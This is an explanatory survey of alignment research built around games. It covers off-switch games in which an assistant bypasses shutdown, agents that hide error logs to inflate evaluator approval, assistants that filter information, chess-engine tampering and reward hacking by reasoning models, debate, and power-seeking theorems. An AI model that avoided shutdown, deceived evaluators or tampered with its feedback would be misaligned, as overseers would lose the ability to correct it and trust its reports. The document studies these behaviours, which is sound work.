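| Wait | +10 (she allows it) | 0 (she switches the robot off) | **5** |

Waiting is best by 3 points, and with other numbers it would still do at least as well as acting or switching off. If the action is worth U, acting earns U and switching off earns 0. Waiting earns the larger of the two, because she allows good actions and stops bad ones. So waiting does better on average than either alternative whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

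A robot that is certain of an action's value gains nothing by waiting for a person to decide. If there is any chance that the person will make a mistake, the robot does better by deciding for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that traditional agents are in this position because they take their reward function for granted.

The person's judgement matters as well. If she gives the wrong answer a fraction q of the time, waiting is worth

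½ × 10 × (1 − q) + ½ × (−6) × q = 5 − 8q

The robot should then wait only if q is below 3/8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more realistic model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and found the same trade-off between the robot's uncertainty and the person's errors. They give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch.

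### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The person in that game knows everything the robot knows and more. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. They kept the shared goal and made the human perfectly rational, so neither bad aims nor bad judgement could explain the result.

In the paper's main example, a user asks an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant obtains some code for the job, and only the assistant knows whether it is legacy code, which works on version 1.0, or modern code, which works on version 2.0. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

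| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits. If the user has version 1.0, running the code is worth (3 − 5) ÷ 2 = −1 on average, so she refuses. If she has version 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5) ÷ 2 = 2, so she agrees. Together they average

(0 + 0 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1

Now suppose the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The user follows the same rule as before, and the average rises to

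(3 + 0 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75

No other pair of strategies does as well, so the assistant bypasses the off switch half the time, even though its goal is identical to the user's. In one of those cases, legacy code on version 2.0, the user would have stopped the assistant if she had known what it was about to run.

Garber and colleagues proved that the assistant loses nothing by always waiting if either of two conditions holds. The first is that the user already knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, even if she can't see the whole state. The second is that the assistant can tell her everything it has observed. In the file example, a single word, "legacy" or "modern", would be enough to raise the average to (3 + 0 + 0 + 5) ÷ 4 = 2. Both conditions become harder to meet when an AI system reads and does far more than its user can follow.

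Giving the user some of the missing information can make matters worse. Garber and colleagues show this with three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely kinds of code:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the user can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always wait. She agrees on version 2.0 and refuses otherwise, which gives an average of 1. If she can see the whole number, she refuses on 1.0 and agrees on 1.1. Those choices are right for code B but wrong for code A, so the assistant does better by running code A without asking. The average rises to 4/3, and the assistant defers less often even though she knows more. Garber and colleagues also constructed games in which letting the assistant send one more kind of message changes its best strategy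 from always waiting to almost never waiting.

The assistant may not be doing anything wrong in these games, since its strategy gives the user the highest average payoff. Garber and colleagues reply that the payoffs may not capture everything a person cares about. A user who wants to be able to stop the assistant for reasons the payoffs leave out has to accept a lower average payoff. In the file example, her average payoff falls by 0.75 points if the assistant always waits. The example also makes shutdown avoidance weaker evidence of bad goals, because an assistant with good goals and private information may avoid shutdown too.

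Real oversight also takes time, which Garber and colleagues left out. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) includes one penalty for asking and another for checking. If the human checks and makes a correction worth D, the pair gains D minus both penalties. If she trusts the AI without checking, the pair loses the penalty for asking and the outcome stays the same. In the +10 and −6 game, waiting was ahead by 3 points, so an average penalty above 3 would make the robot act alone.

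Another response is to stop relying on the shared payoff to produce deference. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the assistant a small set of separate goals and proves that they guarantee corrigibility in an adapted version of Garber and colleagues' game, where the assistant can also send messages. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) describe the approach as lexicographic, meaning the goals have a strict order of priority, and note that it doesn't require the AI to be unsure what people want. In the file example, an assistant that put a working off switch ahead of everything else would always wait and give up the 0.75 points.

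### Feedback from someone who sees only the log

Hidden information also affects how an AI system learns what people want. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Christiano and colleagues tried on Atari games, learns a reward from people's comparisons between examples of behaviour. If people see everything that happens in the examples, and choose between them with the probabilities that the method assumes, enough comparisons determine the total reward of every possible course of events, up to a constant that doesn't affect which behaviour is best.

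Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied what happens when people see only part of what the agent did. In their model, a person looks at the visible part, forms a belief about the rest, and compares how good the two examples probably were. Training then favours the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that looks best on average, which may not be the policy that is best. For each course of events, they define two errors:

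- overestimation error = apparent value − true value, or 0 if that is negative
- underestimation error = true value − apparent value, or 0 if that is negative

They use the averages of these errors to define two kinds of failure, both relative to the truly best policy. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it looks better than the best policy and people overestimate it more. It shows *overjustification* if it is worse than the best policy but people underestimate it less. Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a doctoral student who has an hour a week with a supervisor. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour discussing what to do next, but instead explains the work in such detail that it takes the whole hour.

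Lang and colleagues proved that at least one of these failures must occur when training selects a policy that isn't truly the best and the best policy doesn't look best to the person. They assume that a given state always looks the same to that person.

In their example, an agent earns 1 point for installing graphics drivers. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, a package for running calculations on graphics chips. It earns 10 more points if the installation succeeds and loses 5 if it fails. The agent can also suppress error messages, but it loses another point if this hides a failure. The person sees only a log. If the log mentions only the drivers, the agent either stopped there or hid a failure.

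The table compares a trusting person with a suspicious one. In the trusting case, CUDA installs successfully half the time, and a person who sees the short log thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent hid a failure. In the suspicious case, CUDA installs successfully 10% of the time, and the person thinks that chance is 90%.

| After installing the drivers, the agent | First case, true value | First case, apparent value | Second case, true value | Second case, apparent value |
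|---|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | **1.0** | −4.4 |
| tries CUDA and logs any errors | **3.5** | 3.5 | −2.5 | **−2.5** |
| tries CUDA and hides any errors | 3.0 | **4.5** | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, a hidden failure is worth 1 − 6 = −5. The person values it at ½ × 1 + ½ × (−5) = −2, because she thinks the agent may simply have stopped. Hidden failures occur half the time, so she overestimates the policy by 1.5 points on average. Hiding errors lowers the policy's true value by half a point but adds 1.5 points of overestimation, so it looks one point better than honest logging. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) states the general rule that a worse policy can look best only if the extra error in its favour makes up for its lower true value.

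More suspicion would solve this problem, because if the person thought a hidden failure more than 5/6 likely, hiding errors would look worse to her than logging them. But in the second case, her suspicion causes overjustification. The agent should stop after installing the drivers, but the short log would look like a cover-up. Training therefore selects a policy that attempts an installation that will probably fail, and logs it fully so she can see that nothing is hidden.

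If the software knew what the person believed when she saw each log, it could interpret her choices correctly. Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated human in four settings. Ordinary training found the best policy in none of them. Training that took her beliefs into account found it in three, although they attributed one of those successes to luck. This second method failed in the first case above because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent would have hidden an error. Her choices therefore don't reveal what she thinks of each kind of success separately, however many times she compares the same logs.

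Outside such simulations, nobody has a full list of an evaluator's beliefs. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes describing a belief by a limited set of features that matter to the person, instead of by every possible course of events. *RLHS* (2025) suggests asking people for feedback after they have experienced the outcome, when they have less to guess. It also argues that the problem includes uncertainty about the future as well as facts hidden at the time.

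The problem has also appeared in practice. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* describes an earlier experiment in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand. They sometimes gave the hand positive feedback because they believed it was grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball. Lang and colleagues also cite more recent experiments in which language models learned to deceive evaluators who had limited time or saw only part of the work.

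### An assistant that hides things to help

An assistant may have reasons to hide information even when nobody is grading it. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) call an action observation-interfering if another action would have had the same effects and reward but given the human more information. They proved that even an assistant that shares the human's goals sometimes needs to take such an action.

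In one example, a user asks the assistant on her computer for a list of the CUDA versions she can install. Only the assistant knows which versions work with her other software, and it can only remove versions from the list. Its best strategy is to remove every version that won't work. If only one of four versions works, a user who picks at random succeeds a quarter of the time with the full list and every time with the shortened one.

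Removing a version hides information if we consider that action alone. But a user who knows the assistant's rule can tell from the shortened list which versions work, which she couldn't have learned from the full list. Emmons and colleagues proved that there is always an optimal pair of strategies without interference if we judge the assistant's whole strategy rather than its single actions. The assistant also doesn't need single actions that hide information if it has no private information or can communicate freely with the user. They doubt that communication will usually be free, because messages take time to read and people may not understand them.

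They found two other motives, one of which comes from human error. Suppose a user has to choose between two settings for a command. The wrong one is worth 0, and the right one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The assistant can show her a full manual that gives the exact value, or a summary that says only which setting is better. Under a standard model in which people make more mistakes when the options are close in value, she averages 3.86 with the manual and 3.93 with the summary, a small gain that comes entirely from telling her less.

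The other motive is to find out what the user wants. She may have a strong preference between two types of computer, but if both computers on offer are the same type, her choice won't reveal it. An assistant that has to make many such decisions for her later could benefit from disguising one computer as the other type and seeing which she picks. Most people would call this lying, though the assistant does it for her benefit. The motive disappears if she can state her preference.

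Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game in which a user chooses among five products. She knows one fact about each, the assistant may know another, and the assistant can hide products from her. When the assistant had no private information, each extra product it hid made the result worse on average. When it knew more, hiding more products was worthwhile, until the user lost too much of her own information. When she chose almost at random, the best strategy was to hide four of the five, so the assistant made the decision.

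This complicates monitoring, because software that flagged every case of an assistant removing something from view would flag helpful filtering as well as deception. Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants could disclose when they filter information and let users override them.

### The world beyond the board

In all the games above, the AI stands outside the environment it acts on. Demski and Garrabrant ask what changes when it is part of that environment. For Alexei, their video-game player, the game is a function that turns button presses into pictures. He can work out what each sequence of presses would lead to and choose the best. Their other example, Emmy, lives inside her world and has no such function, because her choice is part of the world she is trying to predict.

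This creates a difficulty even in a trivial decision. Suppose an agent can take $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program and the rules of its world, and it makes decisions by looking for proofs. If it can prove that taking $5 leads to more money than taking $10, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Now consider this statement:

"If I take $5, I get $5, and if I take $10, I get $0."

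1. If the agent proves the statement, its program makes it take the $5.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half is true.
3. It doesn't take the $10. In ordinary logic, an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, so the second half is true as well.
4. A proof of the statement would therefore make the statement true, and the agent can prove that this is so.
5. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, the agent can then prove the statement itself.

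Given enough time to search, the agent finds this proof and takes the $5. More thinking doesn't help, because each step of the proof is valid. A chess program doesn't have this problem, because the rules determine what would follow from any legal move, including the moves it won't make.

Nobody builds chatbots that choose by searching for proofs about themselves, so the example is little evidence of how current systems fail. But it shows that "choose the action with the best result" is incomplete as a theory for an agent that can predict itself. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Wyeth and Hutter try to prove that failures of this general kind occur in versions of AIXI, an idealised learning agent that Hutter devised. Like Alexei, AIXI stands outside its world. Other theorists are building alternatives. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*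 (2025), each agent predicts its own behaviour along with everything else, which helps it anticipate what other agents will believe about it. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) treats the agent as a process running inside its environment, so the environment always has more capacity than the agent.

A more practical side of Demski and Garrabrant's contrast is who controls the score. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020) points out that the usual decision process, and simulated environments built to match it, assume that the agent can't interfere with its feedback. In the real world, an agent might corrupt the program that calculates its reward or influence the people who supervise it. The REALab test platform drops the assumption so that researchers can check whether a design gives an agent a reason to tamper with its feedback.

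In 2025 Palisade Research reported that reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem before answering, sometimes tampered with the game's software when they were losing at chess. A program like AlphaZero can't do this because it can only choose legal moves. A language model that plays by typing commands into a computer has many other actions available, and the chess game is only one part of its environment. A description of the task that included only chess positions and legal moves would therefore leave out the possibility of tampering.

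Such behaviour also occurs outside chess. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found reward hacking in reasoning models from all the leading AI companies. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks increased it substantially, and so did letting a model reason for longer. Standard countermeasures applied when the model was run reduced it but did not eliminate it. The researchers had no access to the companies' training data, so they couldn't tell whether the models were extending tricks that training had rewarded or this style of reasoning leads to shortcuts by itself.

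### The critics use small games too

The arguments against full observation rest largely on games even simpler than the fully observed games being criticised. The file deletion game has four states, and the CUDA example has seven. One reason is that larger games are hard to solve. Garber and colleagues proved that finding the best pair of strategies in their off-switch games is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently for large games. The broader class that Emmons and colleagues study is harder still.

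Small games can therefore also model cases in which some players don't see everything. Leike and colleagues' absent supervisor grid and the file deletion game are both tiny, but only the file deletion game includes a person who has to make decisions without knowing what the AI knows. It does this by adding two private facts and a table of four numbers.

A single small example can disprove a general claim, such as that an AI with the right goals will always accept shutdown by a rational person, but it can't show how often the exception occurs. Garber and colleagues leave open whether situations like theirs are common in the real world. Answering that would require observing AI systems and the people who use them.

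## Did game-playing programs shape theories of what advanced AI would be like?

AlphaGo, the off-switch robot and the assistant that deletes files all have a goal and choose actions to achieve it. Much of alignment theory assumes that advanced AI will work this way. In the 2022 essay *Simulators*, a researcher who writes as janus argued that theorists had made this assumption partly because of the technology of the time, and that it described language models badly.

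janus gave three reasons for the focus on agents. Theoretical arguments suggested that goal-pursuing agents would be dangerous whatever their goal. Agents are also useful, so people would probably build them. And in the 2010s reinforcement learning, which produces agents and was behind the best-known successes in games, looked like the way to general AI. janus still found the theoretical arguments compelling, but thought that models such as GPT-3 had shaken the other two reasons.

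A Go program's move changes the position it faces next, and training favours moves that lead to a win. GPT-3 was trained to predict the next piece of existing text, and its predictions had no effect on the text that followed, so training did not reward it for steering events. janus called it a simulator, because it can continue a text in the manner of almost any character. It will plan a smuggler's route and just as readily write the scene in which the police catch him, because the goals belong to the characters. janus saw no reason to expect GPT-3 to try to make its text more predictable or avoid being switched off, as an agent whose goal was accurate prediction might.

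### Amplification and AlphaGo Zero

Some alignment proposals refer to game-playing programs directly. In October 2017, the month DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, Christiano (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, called the program a proof of concept for an alignment strategy. AlphaGo Zero's network learns to imitate its own search, and Christiano proposed doing something similar with a model that answers questions:

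1. Break a hard question into easier ones, and have the model answer each.
2. Combine the answers into a better one than the model could have given at once.
3. Train the model to give that better answer directly.
4. Repeat with the improved model.

For example, a model that can't determine whether a long contract allows early cancellation may still be able to interpret each clause. After training on the combined answers, it could assess a whole contract in one step and help answer questions about several contracts.

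Christiano liked this approach because it doesn't need a reward function that captures everything people care about. If the first model tries to do what people want, and each round preserves that, the final model should be capable and aligned. He accepted that using tree search to pursue a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment, but hoped that letting a model "think longer" might.

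Readers of his post pointed out a weakness in the comparison. Every game of Go ends with a winner, even between bad players, and the result corrects the network's predictions. A mistaken reading of a contract has no similar check and can become training data for the next round. AlexMennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, added that people measure a Go program's success on a single scale and often don't distinguish its capability from its alignment. An assistant, however, can become more capable without getting better at doing what its user wants.

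The idea doesn't seem to have come from AlphaGo Zero. That same month, the alignment theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described the program's training as "Paul-Christiano-style capability amplification", so the idea already had a name. The analogy made the idea easier to explain, and perhaps easier to believe.

### Debate as a two-player game

The debt to games is much greater in a proposal by Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, which uses self-play as the training method. Its rules are:

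1. Two agents see a question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.
4. One agent's gain is the other's loss.

In their example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to compare everything about the two places, because each agent looks for the most damaging flaw in the other's case. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie.

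Irving and colleagues describe AlphaZero as a debater judged by the rules of Go. A beginner can't tell whether AlphaZero's opening move is good, but can count the score after two copies of AlphaZero play each other to the end of the game.

"AI Safety via Debate" used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them, to show how much a limited judge could learn from perfect debaters. The judge was limited to a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length.

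| Set-up | What the judge can settle | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | Questions it can answer quickly | P |
| One agent offers a solution | Questions whose solutions it can check quickly | NP |
| A second agent may object once | Questions where a good solution survives every objection | Σ₂P |
| The agents alternate for many turns | Anything a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes | PSPACE |

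Counting prime numbers shows how this works. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes from 0 to 15, when there are really six. She has to split her total between the two halves of the range, and Bob chooses which half to dispute:

| Disputed range | Alice's total | How she splits it | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
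| 12–15 | 2 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 14 is not prime, 15 is | 15 |

The judge only has to check the sums and notice that 15 is 3 × 5. If a total is false, at least one of its parts is always false too, so Bob has one to find. A range of a billion numbers would need only about 30 splits.

The theorem assumes perfect play and debaters with unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) sets out versions in which the honest side can win with limited computing power, and still justifies training by self-play in a zero-sum game. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) concedes that few problems come in the form of such games.

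### Six pixels of a digit

Irving and colleagues tested debate on handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection. They trained a neural network, the judge, to recognise a digit from a few randomly chosen pixels. Two debaters then saw the whole image, and one argued for the true digit while the other argued for a false one. The debaters took turns revealing pixels, which they couldn't fake, and the judge decided which of the two digits fitted better.

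| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy, random pixels | Honest wins, liar can change story | Honest wins, liar names a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The test in the last column is demanding because the honest debater got credit for an image only by beating all nine possible lies about it. Making the liar commit to a digit helped the honest debater a great deal, just as committing to a false total constrained Alice in the prime example.

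The debaters chose pixels with a tree search that used AlphaGo Zero's selection rule but no trained network. The experiment therefore shows that honesty was usually the better strategy in this game, but not that agents would learn to be honest. It also didn't test cases where the debaters know something they can't prove to the judge. Irving and colleagues note that a debate about whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody can reveal the coin.

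### Later debate experiments

Debates in ordinary language have had mixed results. In several experiments, people or models answered questions about a long text. Debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text hidden from the judge, but it helped much less consistently when the judge could see everything.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker models judge stronger models' solutions to programming and logic problems. Adding a critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings and made no difference in the other two. In those two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's claims instead of checking them. A single critique gave almost all the benefit. The exchange of replies, the most game-like part of debate, added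 nothing measurable, though it might still matter in training.

People seem to benefit from debate too. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between two statements about unfamiliar science and technology before and after reading a debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is not far above the 50% that guessing would give. A conversation with a single AI adviser, which might be arguing for the wrong answer, didn't help. Results for AI judges varied. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be chance.

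None of those experiments trained the debaters. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to play both solver and critic on mathematics problems. A weaker model voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only for measurement.

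Without a critic, the solver learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose as its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and stayed near its peak for much longer. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap (2.1 of the 4.7 percentage points).

This worked only after the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. In early runs the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something restricts them. AlphaZero could not do this, because the rules of Go determine the winner regardless of playing style.

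### Did AlphaGo Zero show that progress would be sudden?

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had argued since 2008 about "foom", the idea that one AI system could improve so quickly that it overtakes the rest of the world. Hanson expected progress to depend on many specialised tools and on knowledge spread across many companies. Yudkowsky (2017) took AlphaGo Zero as evidence against Hanson's view in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*. The program had a simple design and discarded centuries of human Go knowledge, yet it played better than its predecessors. Go programs had gone from losing to professionals to far surpassing them in about two years, without any program redesigning itself. He granted that Go is a closed system that allows self-play and that AlphaGo was not a general AI.

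Hanson replied that computer scientists already had many simple tools with superhuman abilities, such as methods for sorting lists, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. He said that systems that do many kinds of work had always needed complicated combinations of tools. He argued that foom depended on how one system compared with the whole world across tasks as varied as the economy's, and that a Go program couldn't settle that.

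Language models later provided better evidence, some favouring Yudkowsky and some favouring Hanson. Daniel Kokotajlo commented that much of Yudkowsky's essay also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3, which used a simple design and a lot of computing power to beat more specialised programs. This supports Yudkowsky on design, and Hanson's estimate that human-level AI might take centuries now looks far too long. But language models learned from vast amounts of human writing, the kind of accumulated knowledge that AlphaGo Zero did without. Rival companies have also stayed close together. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, a Google model came close to GPT-6 Astra's score within about two months.

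### Why most goals favour staying switched on

In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that some intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and gathering resources, help with almost any final goal. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues proved a version of this for Markov decision processes, a model of states and actions that also describes noughts and crosses.

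A graph smaller than theirs is enough to show the idea. An agent stands at a fork. If it goes left, it is off for good. If it goes right, it reaches room A, where it can stay or move on to room B and stay there. Suppose the agent cares only about its average reward in the long run, and the rewards per step in the three final places are 1, 2 and 3 in some order:

| Off | Room A | Room B | Best direction |
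|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Right |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Right |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Right |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Right |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Left |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Left |

Going right is best in four of the six cases, even though none of the rewards is for survival itself. With 1,000 rooms to settle in, it would be best in 1,000 of 1,001 cases. The paper applies the same reasoning to Pac-Man. A player who dies reaches one "game over" screen, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of different outcomes, so most reward functions favour staying alive.

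Turner, Smith and colleagues define the power of a state s as

POWER(s) = (1 − γ) ÷ γ × average of [ V(s) − R(s) ]

As before, V(s) is the value of s and γ is the discount. R(s) is the reward for being in s now. The average runs over many possible reward functions. If each place has a random reward between 0 and 1, being off has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number. Room A has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers.

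The proof assumes a finite, fully observed process and an agent that has found the best possible policy. The paper acknowledges that most real tasks are only partially observed and that even superhuman programs rarely play perfectly. The proof also gives every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight, whereas designers try to choose good rewards. It leaves open when an agent that gains power in this sense would take it from anyone else. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) examines how far such theorems support the fear that AI will disempower humanity.

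A sequel, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), doesn't assume full observation, perfect play or a finite number of options. Its result instead requires that changing an agent's target can change what the agent does. An agent that usually finds the better room qualifies even if it sometimes gets lost, unlike one that turns left whatever the rewards are. The paper's main example is another game, Montezuma's Revenge. Full observation made the original proof easier, but the general conclusion didn't depend on it.

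### Turner's second thoughts

Alex Turner, lead author on the 2019 paper, came to doubt the picture of AI behind it. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, he called maximising an objective an "unnatural or improper frame" for producing the properties people want from advanced AI. His 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* argued that, during training, reward strengthens whatever computation led to it and does not automatically become what the agent pursues. The CoinRun agent, for example, was rewarded for getting the coin but learned to run to the end of the level.

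Turner later wrote that he had made this mistake badly in his first power-seeking paper and less badly in the sequel. A critic had told him that the optimal policy for human reproduction would probably include being born with vast knowledge, which is useless for understanding how people behave. Turner eventually agreed, and regretted not listening sooner. He still values the theorems, but thinks they are more informative about agents that actually plan towards some internal goal.

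AlphaZero comes close to being an agent that plans to maximise an explicit objective, because it searches ahead for moves with the best predicted result. One reader objected that Turner's essay treated programs like AlphaZero as a footnote. The CoinRun agent does not search ahead in this way. This description therefore fits the famous board-game programs better than it fits many other products of reinforcement learning.

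### Older than AlphaGo, and newer than GPT-3

The agent picture is older than the programs that janus had in mind. In 2008, five years before DQN, Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. He opened with a chess-playing robot that resists being turned off, but his argument came from the economic theory of rational choice, in which an agent picks whatever it expects to be most valuable. Bostrom's version also came before DQN. Success in games can't have been the source of their picture, but it may have made the picture more convincing and attracted people to work on it.

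Games did have an earlier influence. John von Neumann's work on minimax was about parlour games, and he and Oskar Morgenstern later set out the standard theory of expected utility in their 1944 book on games and economic behaviour. This influence is unrelated to reinforcement learning, and economists have applied the theory to much besides games.

Since janus wrote, companies have started training language models heavily with reinforcement learning and using them as agents that take long sequences of actions. In that training, what a model writes affects what happens next and how much reward it gets, so janus's reason for expecting no steering no longer applies. Reward hacking increases with such training, as one would expect from the agent picture.

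The older picture still leaves some behavior hard to explain, such as the hostile answers GPT-4o gave after training on insecure code. Those answers are easier to explain if the training changed which character the model was simulating than if it gave the model a goal about code.

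## What did a model trained on Othello moves show about how networks represent the world?

A language model such as GPT-3 learns to predict text without seeing anything the text describes. It might do this by using a long list of correlations between words, or by building an internal record of the situation the text describes. It is hard to tell which when the model is trained on ordinary writing, because nobody can say exactly what a correct record would contain.

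In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used Othello, a game in which players flip opposing discs that they trap in a line. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, only on lists of moves. Each move is one of 60 labels, such as C5, for the squares where a player can place a disc. The network, Othello-GPT, starts with no information about the board, the two players or the flipping of discs. It only has to predict a legal next move, so it isn't a rival to champion Othello programs such as Logistello.

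Othello suited the question because the moves played so far determine the board exactly. A short program can use them to compute the colour of every square, so researchers know the true state of the board, which the network never receives and has to work out for itself. Othello also has simpler rules than chess and far too many possible games to memorise.

### Legal moves without a board

Li and colleagues trained one version of the model on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 games between strong players. On new games, the first version's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the second and 93.29% for an untrained network.

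To check for memorisation, the researchers trained another version without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. The error rate was still only 0.02%, so the network must have learned something that applied to lists of moves it had never seen.

### Reading the board with a probe

After each move, every one of the network's eight layers produces 512 numbers, called activations, from which a probe can learn to read a given fact. The simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, calculates a score for each possible answer:

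score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅₁₂x₅₁₂

The x's are the activations, and the w's are weights the probe learns from games where the researchers know the board position. For each square, the probe has one set of weights for "black", one for "white" and one for "empty", and it predicts whichever has the highest score.

Even in the best layer, linear probes got 20.4% of squares wrong, not much better than the roughly 27% for an untrained network. Li and colleagues then tried a nonlinear probe, which has an extra layer of its own, and the error fell to 1.7%. The same kind of probe still got about 25% of squares wrong on an untrained network, so most of the improvement came from what Othello-GPT had learned, rather than from the more flexible probe working out the board by itself from traces of the moves.

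### Changing the board inside the network

An accurate probe shows that the network's activations encode the state of the board, but the network might not use that information. Li and colleagues tested whether it does by adjusting the activations until the probe decoded a board with one square changed, then letting the network finish its calculation. They had to repeat the adjustment in several layers because later layers partly undid it.

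If the network uses the board, its predictions should now be legal on the altered board. Li and colleagues counted as errors the legal moves it missed and the illegal moves it included. It averaged 0.12 errors per test over 1,000 tests, compared with 2.68 for predictions made without the adjustment. In another 1,000 tests, the altered boards were ones that cannot arise in any legal game, and the average was 0.06. The network could not have met these boards in training, so this result is much stronger evidence than the probes alone.

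### "Mine" and "theirs"

Linear probes had performed poorly because they were trained to identify whether a square was black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, instead trained them to identify whether it belonged to the player about to move or the opponent. A linear probe for "mine", "theirs" and "empty" was right about 99.6% of squares in the best layer, while one for colours reached about 75%. Nanda had first described the finding, which came from a personal project, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*.

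Here a disc is "mine" if it belongs to the player about to move. Letters mark rows and numbers mark columns. Black starts with discs on D4 and E5, and White starts with discs on D5 and E4. Black plays C5, which traps the white disc on D5 and turns it black. White replies with C4 and captures the black disc on D4.

| Square | Start, Black to move | After C5, White to move | After C4, Black to move |
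|---|---|---|---|
| E5 | black, mine | black, theirs | black, mine |
| D5 | white, theirs | black, theirs | black, mine |
| D4 | black, mine | black, theirs | white, theirs |
| E4 | white, theirs | white, mine | white, theirs |
| C5 | empty | black, theirs | black, mine |
| C4 | empty | empty | white, theirs |

E5 stays black throughout, but its coding switches between "mine" and "theirs" every turn. When Black captures D5, the disc there changes colour but is still coded "theirs", because it is now White's turn.

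This coding explains why the linear probe for colours failed. If +1 stands for "mine" and −1 for "theirs", and +1 for Black to move and −1 for White, then a disc's colour is the product of the two numbers, with +1 meaning black. After C5, for example, E5 is "theirs" with White to move, so the product is (−1) × (−1) = +1, or black. A linear probe can add activations but can't multiply them, whereas a nonlinear probe can approximate the product. The coding also suits the game, because both players follow the same rules and one set of calculations can serve both.

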